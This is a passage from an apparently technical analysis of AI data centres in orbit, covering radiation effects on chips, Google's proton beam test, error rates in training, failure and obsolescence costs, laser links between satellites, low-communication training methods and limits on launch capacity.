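| 1,200 km | A few mm aluminium | 12,000–20,000 rad | Turyshev |
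| 1,600 km, dawn-dusk | 20 mm water and aluminium | 5,000 rad | Bargatin and colleagues |

Turyshev describes the doses in the table as order-of-magnitude design values. The dose at 600 km behind 3.5 mm of aluminium is nearly seven times the dose at 550 km behind 10 mm, mostly because the shielding is thinner.

Forethought's rule of thumb is that the flux of trapped protons rises tenfold for every 300 km of altitude. At 1,000 km, the top of the range that the FCC approved for SpaceX, the rule implies about 4,700 rad a year behind 10 mm of aluminium. But Bargatin and colleagues used a standard model of the radiation belts and calculated only 1,000 rad a year at 1,600 km. Their thicker shield can't account for such a large gap, so Forethought's rule probably overestimates how fast the flux rises above 800 km. AI1's planned altitude of about 600 km avoids most of this uncertainty.

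Thickening a shield soon brings little extra protection. A 67 MeV (million electronvolt) proton travels about 18 mm through aluminium. By the usual scaling of range with energy, 10 mm of aluminium stops protons up to about 50 MeV, and doubling the thickness raises that only to about 70 MeV. Trapped protons can have energies of hundreds of MeV, and cosmic rays thousands. A shield therefore reduces the dose by absorbing electrons and slower protons, but the fastest particles still get through and cause single-event effects.

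The shield itself is affordable. Aluminium 10 mm thick weighs 27 kg per square metre. If Nvidia succeeds in fitting a rack into a third of its usual volume, a 10 mm shell around it would weigh about 120 kg, or 1 kg per kilowatt. Forethought estimates that launching a 20 mm shell would cost $200,000 at $500 per kg, compared with $9 million for the chips inside.

### Hardened chips and commercial chips

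Spacecraft have traditionally used radiation-hardened processors, whose makers change the materials or circuits to reduce the harm from particles. Van Berkel reports that Starlink satellites use hardened versions of two chips, a small controller and a 7-nanometre programmable processor. He rules out hardening for AI computing because it is expensive, slows chips and is available only in technology several generations old. By comparison, Nvidia's Rubin chips use 3-nanometre technology, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

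A common way to harden a circuit against radiation is to build three copies and use the majority output. Peng, Dandoy and colleagues (2026), in *Single event effects in the HCCStar ASICs for ITk strip upgrade*, tested this in a proton beam on a chip designed for a particle detector at CERN. They expect each bit to flip and be corrected roughly ten times a year in the detector's intense radiation, but they expect the data path they studied to lose only about one ten-billionth of its data. An AI chip with three copies of its arithmetic circuits would need about three times the power for the same work, and so about three times the solar panel and radiator area.

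Lockstep processing runs the same work on two processors and compares their answers. SiliconANGLE suggested that the space module Nvidia announced in March 2026 might support it, because a picture of the module seemed to show two chips. Lockstep catches errors but halves the useful work the processors can do. It suits the computer that steers the satellite far better than the ones that run AI models.

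That leaves ordinary commercial chips behind a shield, with error-correcting memory, frequent restarts and enough spare capacity to make up for failed chips. Whether this is good enough depends on how often the chips fail.

### Google's beam test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues put one of Google's Trillium TPUs and its host server in a 67 MeV proton beam at the University of California, Davis. The chip ran at full power with its heatsinks on. The beam came from below and passed through the chassis, a second heatsink and the circuit board before reaching the chip. It covered both the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory chips beside it. Some tests stressed the memory, others stressed the arithmetic, and one ran a complete AI model.

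A chip behind 10 mm of aluminium is expected to absorb 150 rad a year in orbit, or 750 rad in five years. In testing, the memory began to show irregularities at 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. The other tests continued to pass up to 15,000 rad, the highest dose given to any single chip, and no permanent failure was attributed to dose.

Single particles caused more trouble.

| Fault | Dose per fault | Faults per year at 150 rad |
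|---|---|---|
| Wrong result with no warning | 14–20 rad | 7.5–10 per chip |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad | 3.4 per chip |
| Host crash caused by its memory | 400 rad | 0.4 per server |
| Host crash caused by its processor | 450 rad | 0.3 per server |

The figure for memory errors is an average over 203 events. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also round it to one per 50 rad, or three per chip per year. The silent wrong results came from the processor's core logic and the small memory on the same piece of silicon. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues named high-bandwidth memory as the most error-prone part in an early version of their paper, but named these two parts instead in the revised version.

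One surviving chip is weak evidence of how much chips vary. Even if 95% of Trillium chips failed before 15,000 rad, one picked at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of surviving. Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% fail would require testing about 300 chips without a failure. The large margin is still reassuring, since 15,000 rad is 20 times the expected dose.

The test also can't rule out rare destructive faults. No permanent failure occurred in 15,000 rad, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as one per 5,000 rad, which would destroy 3% of chips a year in orbit. The proton beam also contains none of the heavy nuclei found in cosmic rays. These nuclei leave much denser tracks of charge than protons do and are more likely to cause latch-up.

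Beam tests also deliver radiation much faster than a chip would receive it in orbit. Google's weakest beam delivered a year's dose in 75 minutes, and its strongest delivered five years' worth in 45 seconds. Years of heat, vacuum and slow irradiation may age a chip differently.

NASA's tests of commercial graphics chips had similar results. Bargatin and colleagues report that none failed permanently at doses up to 6,000 rad, but that radiation periodically interrupted them and forced a reboot.

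### Why errors matter more for training

At three uncorrectable memory errors per chip per year, a group of 10,000 chips would have one about every 18 minutes. Forethought estimates only 0.01 to 0.1 errors per chip per year, which would mean between one every four days and one every nine hours for the same group.

Forethought starts from hundreds of raw bit flips per day in each chip's memory. Standard error-correcting codes repair any single flipped bit in a protected block, so Forethought counts only cases where two bits flip in the same block. If it treated the flips as independent, it missed faults that corrupt many bits at once. *RangeGuard* (2026), a paper on memory errors in AI chips, describes such a fault on the ground, in which one defective driver circuit corrupts 32 bits together and overwhelms the memory's built-in correction.

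Forethought also cites Google's estimate of one failure per 10 million inferences, apparently without noticing that it conflicts with Forethought's own figure. If each inference takes a second, Google's estimate works out to about three failures a year. A measurement based on 203 events deserves more weight than a calculation, although Nvidia's chips may behave differently from Google's.

For comparison, *RangeGuard* reports that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted Meta's training of a Llama 3 model 72 times in 54 days on 16,384 H100 chips, or 0.03 times per chip per year. Radiation in space would cause about as many of these errors as already occur on the ground by Forethought's estimate, and about 100 times as many by Google's measurement.

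In inference, an error usually spoils one answer or forces one group of chips to restart. In training, the chips exchange results at every step, so one failed chip can stop them all. Operators protect themselves by saving the state of the model at intervals, called checkpoints, and returning to the last one after a fault. In Turyshev's model the fraction of time lost is about

t_c/τ + R(t_r + τ/2)

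where τ is the time between checkpoints, t_c the time to save one, t_r the time to restart and R the rate of faults. The first term is the cost of saving. The second is the cost of each fault, which includes the restart and, on average, half an interval of lost work. The best interval is about √(2t_c/R).

The table applies this to 10,000 chips, assuming that saving takes 10 seconds, restarting takes a minute and every uncorrectable error stops the whole group.

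| Errors per chip per year | Time between errors | Training time lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.7 days | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 9 hours | 2.7% |
| 3 | 18 minutes | 20% |

With 100,000 chips and three errors per chip per year, a fault would occur every 105 seconds and a training run would make almost no progress. Developers could avoid much of this delay by restarting only the affected chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say that the effect of these errors on training needs further study.

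Silent errors are harder to handle because nothing triggers a restart. At Google's rates, 10,000 chips would produce one every five to seven minutes. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) explains why error-correcting memory misses them. When a particle strikes the H100's multiplication circuits, the result is wrong before it reaches memory, so the memory stores the wrong number as if it were correct. The paper proposes checking the results of each multiplication, repairing up to four errors in each row of numbers and recomputing anything worse.

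Inference also needs such checks. In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026), researchers ran an image classifier on a small programmable chip in a proton beam. The system hung seven times, which was easy to notice. Twice it kept running but gave wrong answers. In the longer episode, it assigned 39 images in a row to the same wrong category at its normal speed, and the monitoring software did not detect the error. The operator of an orbiting system could catch such errors by regularly sending it questions with known answers and reloading the model if it answers incorrectly.

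### Evidence from orbit

Starcloud reports that its H100 ran a version of Google's Gemini and trained a small language model in December 2025, a month after launch. According to Data Center Frontier's *Starcloud Launches Orbital AI Data Center With NVIDIA H100 GPU*, the main aim was to test whether a powerful chip could work reliably in space. Starcloud's account shows that such a chip can work there, but gives no count of errors or restarts. Even a full year without a failure would be weak evidence of reliability, since a chip with a 9% annual failure rate has a 91% chance of surviving the year.

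General-purpose computers, including commercial servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise, have run on the International Space Station for years. This supports the case for commercial hardware, but conditions on the Station are easier than they would be for AI1. The Station orbits at about 400 km, where Forethought estimates the radiation dose is a third of that at 550 km, and astronauts can help if something breaks.

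Nvidia has no flight results yet for its large space computer. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit* that it will launch in 2027. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company's smaller Thor chip is "radiation approved" and already in satellites, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *NVIDIA’s Space 1 Vera Rubin Brings Data Center Computing to Orbit*. He did not say what radiation dose the chip had survived or how often it made errors.

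The four TPUs that Google launched in October 2026 could soon provide better evidence. If the beam test is right and the chips' shielding is similar to what Google assumed, they should have about 14 uncorrectable memory errors in a year of continuous running. Forethought's estimate implies fewer than one. The real count will be lower because the chips have to stop and cool after 15 minutes, but if Google publishes the data, a year or two of it should still show which estimate is closer.

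### Ordinary failures

Chips also fail on the ground. Forethought bases its 9% annual failure rate on Meta's cluster, which had 419 hardware failures in 54 days. Counting all 419 would give 17% a year, so Forethought must have counted only about half, presumably those involving the chips and their memory. Some of these were probably temporary faults that a restart fixed. The cluster may also have had more failures than usual because it was new, and a satellite operator could run chips for a few weeks before launch and discard those that fail. So 9% may be too high for permanent failures, excluding any caused by radiation or launch.

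At 9% a year, 38% of the chips are dead after five years, but most of those worked for part of that time. The average fraction working is

(1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

where T is five years and λ, the continuous failure rate, is 0.094 per year. This gives 80%, an average loss of 20%.

Forethought adds 38% to the cost of everything except the computers, because that share of the chips has failed by the end of five years. This is too much for an operator who wants a certain total amount of work over the five years, which takes only 25% more equipment (1/0.80). It is too little for an operator who must still have full capacity on the last day, which takes 60% more (1/0.62).

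| Basis for the allowance | Extra equipment | Five-year cost per gigawatt, launch at $100 per kg |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | 0% | $32.4 billion |
| Average loss | 25% | $34.1 billion |
| Forethought's figure | 38% | $35.0 billion |
| Full capacity after five years | 60% | $36.5 billion |

The 25% figure is the fairest for comparing costs. Chips that fail at the same rate provide about four years of work out of five, whether on the ground or in orbit. On the ground, a technician replaces a failed chip, while in orbit its share of the solar panel and radiator goes to waste. Correcting the allowance makes orbit about $0.9 billion cheaper per gigawatt than Forethought calculated. The cheapest ground data centre costs $36.8 billion.

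That advantage disappears if chips fail faster in orbit than on the ground, because the operator then loses expensive chips as well as the equipment around them. The next table keeps the failure rate on the ground at 9% and changes only the rate in orbit.

| Chips failing per year in orbit | Cost of the same amount of work |
|---|---|
| 6% | $31.7 billion |
| 9% | $34.1 billion |
| 12% | $36.9 billion |
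| 15% | $39.8 billion |
| 20% | $45.2 billion |

If the share of chips that fail each year rises from 9% to 12%, computing in orbit costs as much as on the ground, even with launch at $100 per kg. Google's beam test can't rule out that increase, because its result is consistent with radiation killing up to 3% of chips a year. If 20 more chips were tested to the same dose without a failure, that limit would fall to about 0.15% a year, at least for protons. The tests would cost very little compared with a gigawatt of satellites.

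### Spares and robots

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call redundancy the simplest answer to failed chips. Operators can either pack spare chips into each satellite and switch them on as others fail, or let each satellite lose computing capacity and launch more satellites. In Forethought's $100 scenario, the chips cost almost four times as much as everything else, including launch, so leaving part of a solar panel unused is cheaper than carrying idle chips that become obsolete.

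Software has to run on fewer chips as they fail. At a 9% annual failure rate, a satellite with 72 chips would have about 65 working after one year and 45 after five. A model that needed 64 chips at once would no longer fit after about 15 months, whereas one that ran on groups of eight could keep using most of the working chips.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, also by Turyshev, examines using robots to repair satellites instead. The design divides each megawatt into 200 cartridges of 5 kilowatts that a robot can replace. Turyshev assumes that 12% of cartridges fail each year, a planning figure, not a measurement. With pumps, storage and other parts included, each megawatt needs about 70 repairs a year and another 323 to 349 planned replacements, mostly to upgrade parts before they fail.

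Robots have done similar jobs in orbit, but far less often. Turyshev's examples include Dextre, which ground operators use to replace batteries and cameras on the Space Station, and commercial spacecraft that have docked with ageing satellites to extend their lives. No robot has swapped parts hundreds of times a year without help, or repaired another robot. At 400 operations per megawatt per year, even robots that succeed 99% of the time would leave a one-gigawatt data centre with 4,000 unfinished jobs a year.

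Servicing makes more sense for heavy satellites than for light ones. With robots, spare parts and a reserve satellite, Turyshev's nominal design weighs 61 kg per kilowatt and needs another 6.6 kg per kilowatt of deliveries each year, for a total of about 160 kg per kilowatt over 15 years. Launching three generations of unserviced satellites at 49 kg per kilowatt, with 25% extra to make up for dead chips, would take about 184 kg per kilowatt. Three generations at AI1's claimed mass would take only 53 to 68 kg per kilowatt, so if SpaceX achieves that mass, replacing satellites is a better choice than servicing them.

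### Obsolescence

Old chips become uneconomic even if they keep working. Forethought expects new chips to do 5 to 10 times as much work per watt every few years, so it assumes a five-year life for satellites. In Turyshev's model, annual losses of 10% multiply costs by 1.27, and adding 20% annual obsolescence raises that multiplier to 1.93.

The larger figure overstates the disadvantage of orbit, because chips on the ground become obsolete too. Turyshev's formula gives 1.58 for a ground data centre that keeps its chips for five years, with the same obsolescence and no failures. On this measure, orbit is 1.22 times as expensive as the ground. That is slightly less than the 1.27 without obsolescence, because failures late in a chip's life matter less when the chip is already out of date.

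A ground operator can install new chips as soon as they are worth buying and keep the building, power supply and cooling, while a satellite operator without servicing robots must replace the whole satellite. Chips for orbit also lose value while they wait for assembly, testing and launch. If they lose 20% a year, a six-month delay costs about 10% of their value.

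## Data links between satellites and to the ground

A satellite with power, cooling and working chips is useful only if data reaches the chips fast enough. The required speed depends mainly on whether the chips are training a model or running one.

Developers usually split up training by giving each group of chips a copy of the model and its own share of the text. Each group calculates adjustments, called gradients, to every parameter (the numbers that make up the model) to reduce its errors. All the groups have to average their gradients before starting the next step, so a slow network leaves every chip waiting. In inference, satellites can answer separate requests without communicating with one another, as long as each can hold the whole model.

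### Lasers between satellites

Commercial laser links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second (Gbps), according to Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. Starcloud has ordered more than 50 small Starlink lasers that carry up to 25 Gbps over as much as 4,000 km (Converge Digest's *Starcloud Taps SpaceX Starlink Laser Links for Orbital Data Centers*). In Google's data centres, each TPU connects to other chips at hundreds of Gbps, so a satellite with one commercial laser link would have less capacity than a single chip has on the ground.

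Long-range links need only about a microwatt of received light. Google wants to use the fast transceivers found in data centres, which send many wavelengths at once and need hundreds of microwatts. Because received power falls with the square of distance, these transceivers work only at shorter range. With a 10 cm telescope, 24 wavelengths would work up to about 300 km. At much shorter distances, the beams are narrow enough for several to fit side by side in the same telescope, with 4 at 2.5 km, 16 at 630 metres and 64 at 150 metres. This is why Google's plan puts neighbouring satellites only 100 to 200 metres apart.

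The target for each link between satellites is 10 terabits per second (Tbps). Google's bench test reached 0.8 Tbps each way, 8% of the target, and did not involve keeping a beam pointed between two moving satellites.

The satellites need little fuel to stay in formation because each follows a slightly different path with the same period, so the cluster returns to its original shape after each orbit. Earth's bulge slowly distorts this pattern. Google's team slightly adjusts the cluster's proportions, which cuts the drift to less than 3 metres per second a year for each kilometre from the centre.

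Pénot and Balakrishnan found a tighter arrangement in *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters* (2026). If the cluster lies in a plane tilted by 60° to the orbit, the satellites circle its centre at fixed distances from one another, like points on a wheel. With a minimum spacing of 100 metres, 367 satellites fit within a 1 km radius, compared with Google's 81. But because of the tilt, satellites more than 19 metres in radius start to shade one another. AI1, with its 70-metre wingspan, would need a spacing of about 185 metres, so only a little over 100 would fit.

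### 8,000 satellites against 8,000 racks

In van Berkel's comparison, each of 8,000 satellites represents one rack on the ground. This is a fair match for AI1, which NVIDIA (2026) says will carry a version of Nvidia's 72-chip Vera Rubin rack. He arranges the satellites either in a flat grid, with four lasers each, or in a cube, with six lasers each. Satellites on one edge also connect to those on the opposite edge.

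He measures each network by its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the computers can send data to the other half. If N is the number of racks or satellites, B the capacity of one link and W the number of links leaving each ground rack, his formulas are:

- Ground network: ½ × N × W × B
- Flat grid: 2 × N^(1/2) × B
- Cube: 2 × N^(2/3) × B

The ground network's capacity grows in proportion to the number of racks because layers of switches connect them. In a grid of satellites, only the links that cross the line between the two halves count, so capacity per satellite falls as the grid grows. The factor of 2 accounts for the edge-to-edge links, which also connect the halves.

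| Network | Calculation | Bisection bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Ground | ½ × 8,000 × 72 × 100 GB/s | 28,800 TB/s |
| Flat grid | 2 × 90 × 12.5 GB/s | 2.25 TB/s |
| Cube | 2 × 400 × 12.5 GB/s | 10 TB/s |

The 12.5 gigabytes per second is Starlink's 100 Gbps laser.

Van Berkel considers a model with a trillion parameters that processes a million tokens at each training step. At six operations per parameter per token, a step takes 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, which the ground data centre finishes in 3 milliseconds. He assumes that 12 bytes per parameter, or 12 terabytes, must cross between the halves. That takes 5.3 seconds in the flat grid and 1.2 seconds in the cube, so training is 1,800 and 400 times slower, respectively, than on the ground. Van Berkel calls his modelling crude, but concludes that cost-effective training of the largest models in orbit is not credible within two to three years, and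 that even ten years looks optimistic.

### Larger batches and faster lasers

The 3-millisecond step suggests that van Berkel's batch, the text processed in one step, is too small for a machine this large. A million tokens spread over 8,000 racks is 125 per rack, or fewer than two per chip. DeepSeek v3, a 671-billion-parameter model, used batches of 63 million tokens, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A larger batch takes more computing but produces the same volume of gradients, so the network has more time to deliver them.

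The next table repeats van Berkel's calculation with this batch and with faster lasers. It gives the ratio of the time to exchange gradients to the time to compute them. When this ratio is below 1, the network can mostly keep up with the computation.

| Laser | Tokens per step | Flat grid | Cube |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Gbps | 1 million | 1,800 | 400 |
| 100 Gbps | 63 million | 28 | 6 |
| 800 Gbps | 63 million | 3.5 | 0.8 |
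| 10 Tbps | 1 million | 18 | 4 |
| 10 Tbps | 63 million | 0.3 | 0.06 |

These ratios are lower limits. Van Berkel notes that common methods of averaging gradients on a grid send the data across it two or three times. Many current models also use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the amount of computing but not the amount of gradient data. If a model used a tenth of its parameters per token, every ratio in the table would be ten times higher.

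The table leaves out another bottleneck, the bandwidth of each satellite's lasers. In van Berkel's analysis, each satellite holds a full copy of the AI model and has to send all its gradients through its own lasers. Six 100 Gbps lasers carry about 1% of the 57.6 Tbps that leaves his ground rack, so training could still be about 100 times slower than on the ground, even with large batches. Six 10 Tbps lasers would match the rack.

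Van Berkel is therefore right about today's lasers, but lasers that met Google's target would close most of the gap. He accepts that such lasers could be "a potential game changer" but expects delays to remain a problem, because data must hop through many satellites. He estimates that crossing the flat grid would take up to 1.8 milliseconds, compared with 4 microseconds on the ground. With the larger batch, a step takes 190 milliseconds, so each crossing would add at most about 1%.

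### A ground-style network in orbit

Pénot and Balakrishnan showed that a cluster of satellites can reproduce the layered network of a ground data centre, instead of forming a grid, if some satellites act as switches. Their optimisation program assigned a role to each satellite and allowed only laser paths that stay clear throughout the orbit. It found a solution for every network of three or more layers that they tried, in clusters up to 2 km in radius. It often found none for networks with one or two layers, which need more direct links between satellites.

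The drawback is the number of switching satellites. By Pénot and Balakrishnan's formula, the share of satellites left for computing is

k/(k + 4L − 6)

where k is the number of lasers on each switching satellite and L is the number of layers. With 12 lasers, the most they tested, connecting 7,776 computing satellites takes six layers and 11,664 switching satellites. With 180 lasers each, three layers would be enough and only 3% of the satellites would be switches, but nobody has built a satellite that can aim 180 lasers at once. The switching satellites would need no rack of AI chips and could be much lighter than the others, though an operator would still have to build and launch them.

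### Training with less communication

Researchers have trained models without averaging gradients at every step, although Van Berkel sees no obvious alternative to it. In a method called DiLoCo, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups combine their changes. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reports that groups can train separately for up to 500 steps with only a small loss in quality, which cuts the data exchanged by a factor of 500.

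Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google developed a version in which no group waits for the others (*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, 2026). They trained models of up to 9 billion parameters in eight groups and matched the quality of ordinary training. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that the method needed 0.84 Gbps of bandwidth instead of 198 Gbps in a simulation of eight data centres. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps.

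This approach would also help with the frequent memory errors expected in orbit, because a fault stops only one group. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year, training split into eight groups spent 88% of its time on useful work. Conventional training spent 58%, even when it could continue on the remaining chips.

With this method, 100 Gbps lasers look workable for van Berkel's satellites. With the larger batch, 500 steps would take about 95 seconds. Sending a trillion gradients, each compressed to 4 bits, would take 40 seconds over one laser, so the transfer could run while the satellites keep training.

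Training across many groups of satellites would take more computing. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one group to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. Extrapolating to 10,000 groups, it estimates that training would take six times as much computing. No published cost estimate makes orbit cheap enough to offset that increase. In Forethought's cheapest scenario, a gigawatt in orbit costs 18% less than on the ground. Douillard, Rush and colleagues found almost no loss with eight groups, but eight groups of 1,000 satellites would still need very fast laser links between the satellites in each group.

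Other experiments have tested training over slow links, though none approaches the size of a leading model's training run. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, with participants sending only the largest changes. A model too big for one satellite could have its layers split among several. *Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) reports that a 70-billion-parameter model split into four parts could keep its chips busy more than 97% of the time over links of 1 Gbps or less, with a small loss in quality. In *SPICE* (2026), training speed hardly changed when the researchers cut the links from 10 to 1 Gbps, but their largest test model had 551 million parameters and ran on eight chips in one machine. Epoch AI estimates that the largest internet training runs completed by the end of 2025 used about a thousandth as much computing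 as the largest conventional ones.

Reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, may suit satellites better. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and the developer trains the model on the results. Making the attempts is inference, and it takes most of the computing. Epoch AI reports that one such project, INTELLECT-2, used four times as much computing for the attempts as for the training. Satellites could make the attempts while a data centre on the ground updates the model. The copies on the satellites can be a few updates out of date, and sending up a new trillion-parameter model, at one byte per parameter, would take about 13 minutes at 10 Gbps.

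### Running a model on one satellite or several

Van Berkel finds that a model that fits on one satellite runs inference as fast in orbit as on the ground, because the chips' memory speed is the limit. He estimates that serving many users with a trillion-parameter model takes a handful of racks today, but expects that one satellite will be enough as chips become more efficient.

*Disaggregated LLM Inference in Space* (Troch, Sanchez-Vital and colleagues, 2026) examines two ways to split the work between satellites when it doesn't fit on one. In one, a satellite reads the prompt and sends its intermediate results, called the KV cache, to another satellite that writes the answer. The cache is 3 to 13 gigabytes for prompts of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, but it is sent only once per request. The transfer accounts for 24 to 31% of the wait for the first token at 100 Gbps, and 4 to 6% at 800 Gbps.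 Moving the satellites 1,000 km apart adds 3 milliseconds.

The other method splits each layer of the model between two satellites, so data travels back and forth at every layer for every token. For a model with 94 layers, placing the satellites 100 km apart would add 63 milliseconds per token and limit each user to about 16 tokens per second. To deliver 100 tokens per second, the satellites would have to be within 1 to 3 km of each other, even with 800 Gbps links.

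Most inference therefore doesn't need Google's tight formation. *AstraLLM* (2026) proposes spacing satellites evenly around the dawn-dusk orbit and linking neighbours with 400 Gbps lasers. Each conversation's cache would normally stay on one satellite.

Users would notice little delay in a chat with an AI in orbit. Troch and colleagues calculate that a signal's round trip would take about 5 milliseconds for someone directly below the orbit and 80 milliseconds for someone a quarter of the way around the world, whose signals would pass through other satellites. The delay matters more for AI agents. An agent in orbit that used tools on the ground 100 times in a row could spend 8 seconds waiting for signals to travel.

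### The link to the ground

Lasers can also send data to the ground, and tests have reached 100 to 200 Gbps. The average rate is far lower because clouds block the beam and a satellite spends most of its time out of sight of any given station. Turyshev estimates the average rate by multiplying the peak rate by the fraction of time a station is in view, the chance of clear sky, the satellite's share of station time, and an allowance for other losses.

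A 100 Gbps laser link averages 7 Gbps with one ground station if a station is in view 20% of the time, each station has a 50% chance of clear sky and 30% is lost to other causes. The average rises to 13.1 Gbps with four stations and 13.9 Gbps with eight. Extra stations add little beyond four because at least one of the four is usually clear. This assumes that the stations' weather is independent, which requires them to be far apart. Turyshev also holds the time in view at 20%, although stations around the world, or a relay through Starlink, would raise it.

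If 2,000 satellites share 1,000 ground receivers equally, each can transmit half the time. Radio passes through cloud but carries less data than laser links. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider radio sufficient for a pilot project.

Turyshev judges whether a job suits a satellite by dividing the data it exchanges with the ground by the energy its computing uses. A one-megawatt satellite running at half load uses 500 kilowatt-hours in an hour. A steady 10 Gbps link carries 4,500 gigabytes in an hour, or 9 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour. A job that needs more data per kilowatt-hour than this leaves chips idle. Larger satellites need proportionally more lasers to maintain the same ratio. With one 200 Gbps laser, four stations and an 80% load, the limit is 148 gigabytes per kilowatt-hour for a 100-kilowatt satellite but 1.5 for a 10-megawatt one.

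Text inference fits easily within the data limit in Turyshev's example. The University of Austin team estimates that a chip with coolant at 45 °C uses 0.213 joules per token, so a kilowatt-hour produces about 17 million tokens. At roughly four bytes each, those tokens total 0.07 gigabytes, less than 1% of the limit. An AI1 satellite running at average power would send down about 18 megabits per second. Prompts 50 times as long as the answers would also fit within the limit.

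Ground links can also support training if the operator uploads the data in advance. Turyshev warns that this upload could be the main difficulty. It is manageable for text, since DeepSeek v3's 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 13 hours at 10 Gbps, but video would take much longer.

Jobs that constantly read and write large files on the ground are poorly suited to data centers in space. A coding agent, for example, may repeatedly fetch parts of a large software project. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Communication-Efficient Space Data Centers*, propose sending compact summaries of the relevant information instead of raw data. This could work for images, where a model may need only certain features, but an agent editing software needs the exact text.

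## How much can be launched and kept in Earth orbit

Satellites wear out, however cheap launches become. At a steady launch rate, the computing capacity in orbit therefore stops growing once old satellites retire as fast as new ones arrive.

### Launches times lifetime

If operators launch A gigawatts of computing a year and each satellite lasts T years, the fleet reaches its full size after T years and then stays at

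S = A × T

From then on, every launch only replaces a satellite that has retired.

Musk proposes launching a million tonnes a year, which would take 5,000 to 6,700 Starship flights, or 14 to 18 a day. At his figure of 10 kg per kilowatt, those launches would add 100 gigawatts a year, and if each satellite lasted five years, the fleet would level off at 500 gigawatts. At 49 kg per kilowatt, the mass of Turyshev's example cluster, they would add about 20 gigawatts a year, and the fleet would level off near 100 gigawatts.

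If 9% of chips fail each year, about 80% of the fleet's chips work at any time. That would reduce the fleet's working capacity from 500 gigawatts to about 400, or from 100 gigawatts to about 80.

A letter from SpaceX to the FCC suggests a mass between these two. In the letter, dated 29 May, SpaceX (2026) listed its computing satellites at 3,000 kg, with a total area of 800 square metres. That is close to the combined area of AI1's panels and radiator, so the letter probably describes AI1 or something very similar. At an average of 120 kilowatts, 3,000 kg is 25 kg per kilowatt, compared with the 14 to 18 that SpaceX's specification implies. The 3,000 kg figure fits the reported 30 to 50 satellites per launch better than the lighter figure does, because fifty 3-tonne satellites weigh 150 tonnes, a full Starship load. However, a company may file a high figure to leave room for changes.

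The table gives the size at which the fleet would settle, assuming 150 tonnes per launch, five-year lives and no failed chips.

| Starship launches per year | At 10 kg/kW | At 25 kg/kW | At 49 kg/kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 (US ceiling, May 2026) | 11 GW | 4 GW | 2 GW |
| 1,095 (Forethought's slow scenario) | 82 GW | 33 GW | 17 GW |
| 6,700 (a million tonnes) | 500 GW | 200 GW | 100 GW |
| 10,000 (Forethought's fast scenario) | 750 GW | 300 GW | 150 GW |

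Chips on the ground also become obsolete after about five years, so computing there levels off too if chip production stays constant.

### Licences, ships and chips

The ceiling of 145 launches a year comes from site approvals by the Federal Aviation Administration, which licenses American launches. Forethought estimates that this many launches would add about half a gigawatt of computing a year. The ceiling isn't limiting SpaceX yet, since Starship flew only four times between January and early December 2026. For orbit to take a substantial share of AI computing, Forethought thinks the ceiling would have to rise at least 35-fold, to about 5,000 launches a year. It considers this plausible because two recent executive orders direct US agencies to speed up or drop environmental reviews of launches. But it warns that so many launches could provoke new opposition.

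Forethought's two build-out scenarios differ mainly in when Starship becomes rapidly reusable, how many factories build it and how soon each ship can fly again. The slow scenario assumes one new factory and six days between flights, and 18 Starships launch about 4 gigawatts in 2031. The fast scenario assumes two new factories by the end of 2027 and one day between flights. In it, at least 48 Starships make over 10,000 flights in 2028, and up to 100 gigawatts is running in orbit by the end of 2030.

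Both scenarios need ships that last much longer than Forethought's cost estimates assume. Its launch cost of $100 per kg corresponds to ten flights per ship. In the slow scenario, each of the 18 ships flies 61 times in 2031 alone. If ships lasted only ten flights, that year would require 110 of them. In the fast scenario, 48 ships would average about 200 flights each in one year, and still more than 100 if the fleet doubled during the year. Launching a million tonnes a year would use up 670 ships annually at ten flights each, or about 270 at 25 flights each. SpaceX has discussed building roughly 365 a year.

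Even with the heavy satellites, at 49 kg per kilowatt, launching a million tonnes a year would add roughly twice as much capacity as the world's data centres are projected to add. The IEA's projection implies that those data centres will grow by an average of about 11 gigawatts a year to 2030. Van Berkel notes that projected construction in 2030 is well below Musk's figure of 100 gigawatts a year.

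This is why Forethought expects chip production to become the tighter limit. Launching a hundred gigawatts a year would take about 830,000 AI1 satellites, carrying 60 million chips in total. Forethought budgets $25.6 billion per gigawatt for computing hardware, so the hardware would cost $2.6 trillion, whereas launching a million tonnes at $100 per kg would cost $100 billion. In the slow scenario, launch capacity would still be the limit, because 4 gigawatts a year would use only a modest share of the world's AI chips. Chips would probably become the limit once launches reached tens of gigawatts a year, unless SpaceX's planned chip venture with Tesla greatly increases supply.

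### Room in the dawn-dusk band

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues write that terawatts of computing could fit in dawn-dusk orbits, but they don't give a calculation. There is enough sunlight for this. The flat ring above the day-night line, between 600 and 1,000 km up, has an area of 18 million square kilometres. Solar panels producing 250 watts per square metre would supply a terawatt from 4,000 square kilometres, or 0.02% of the ring's area.

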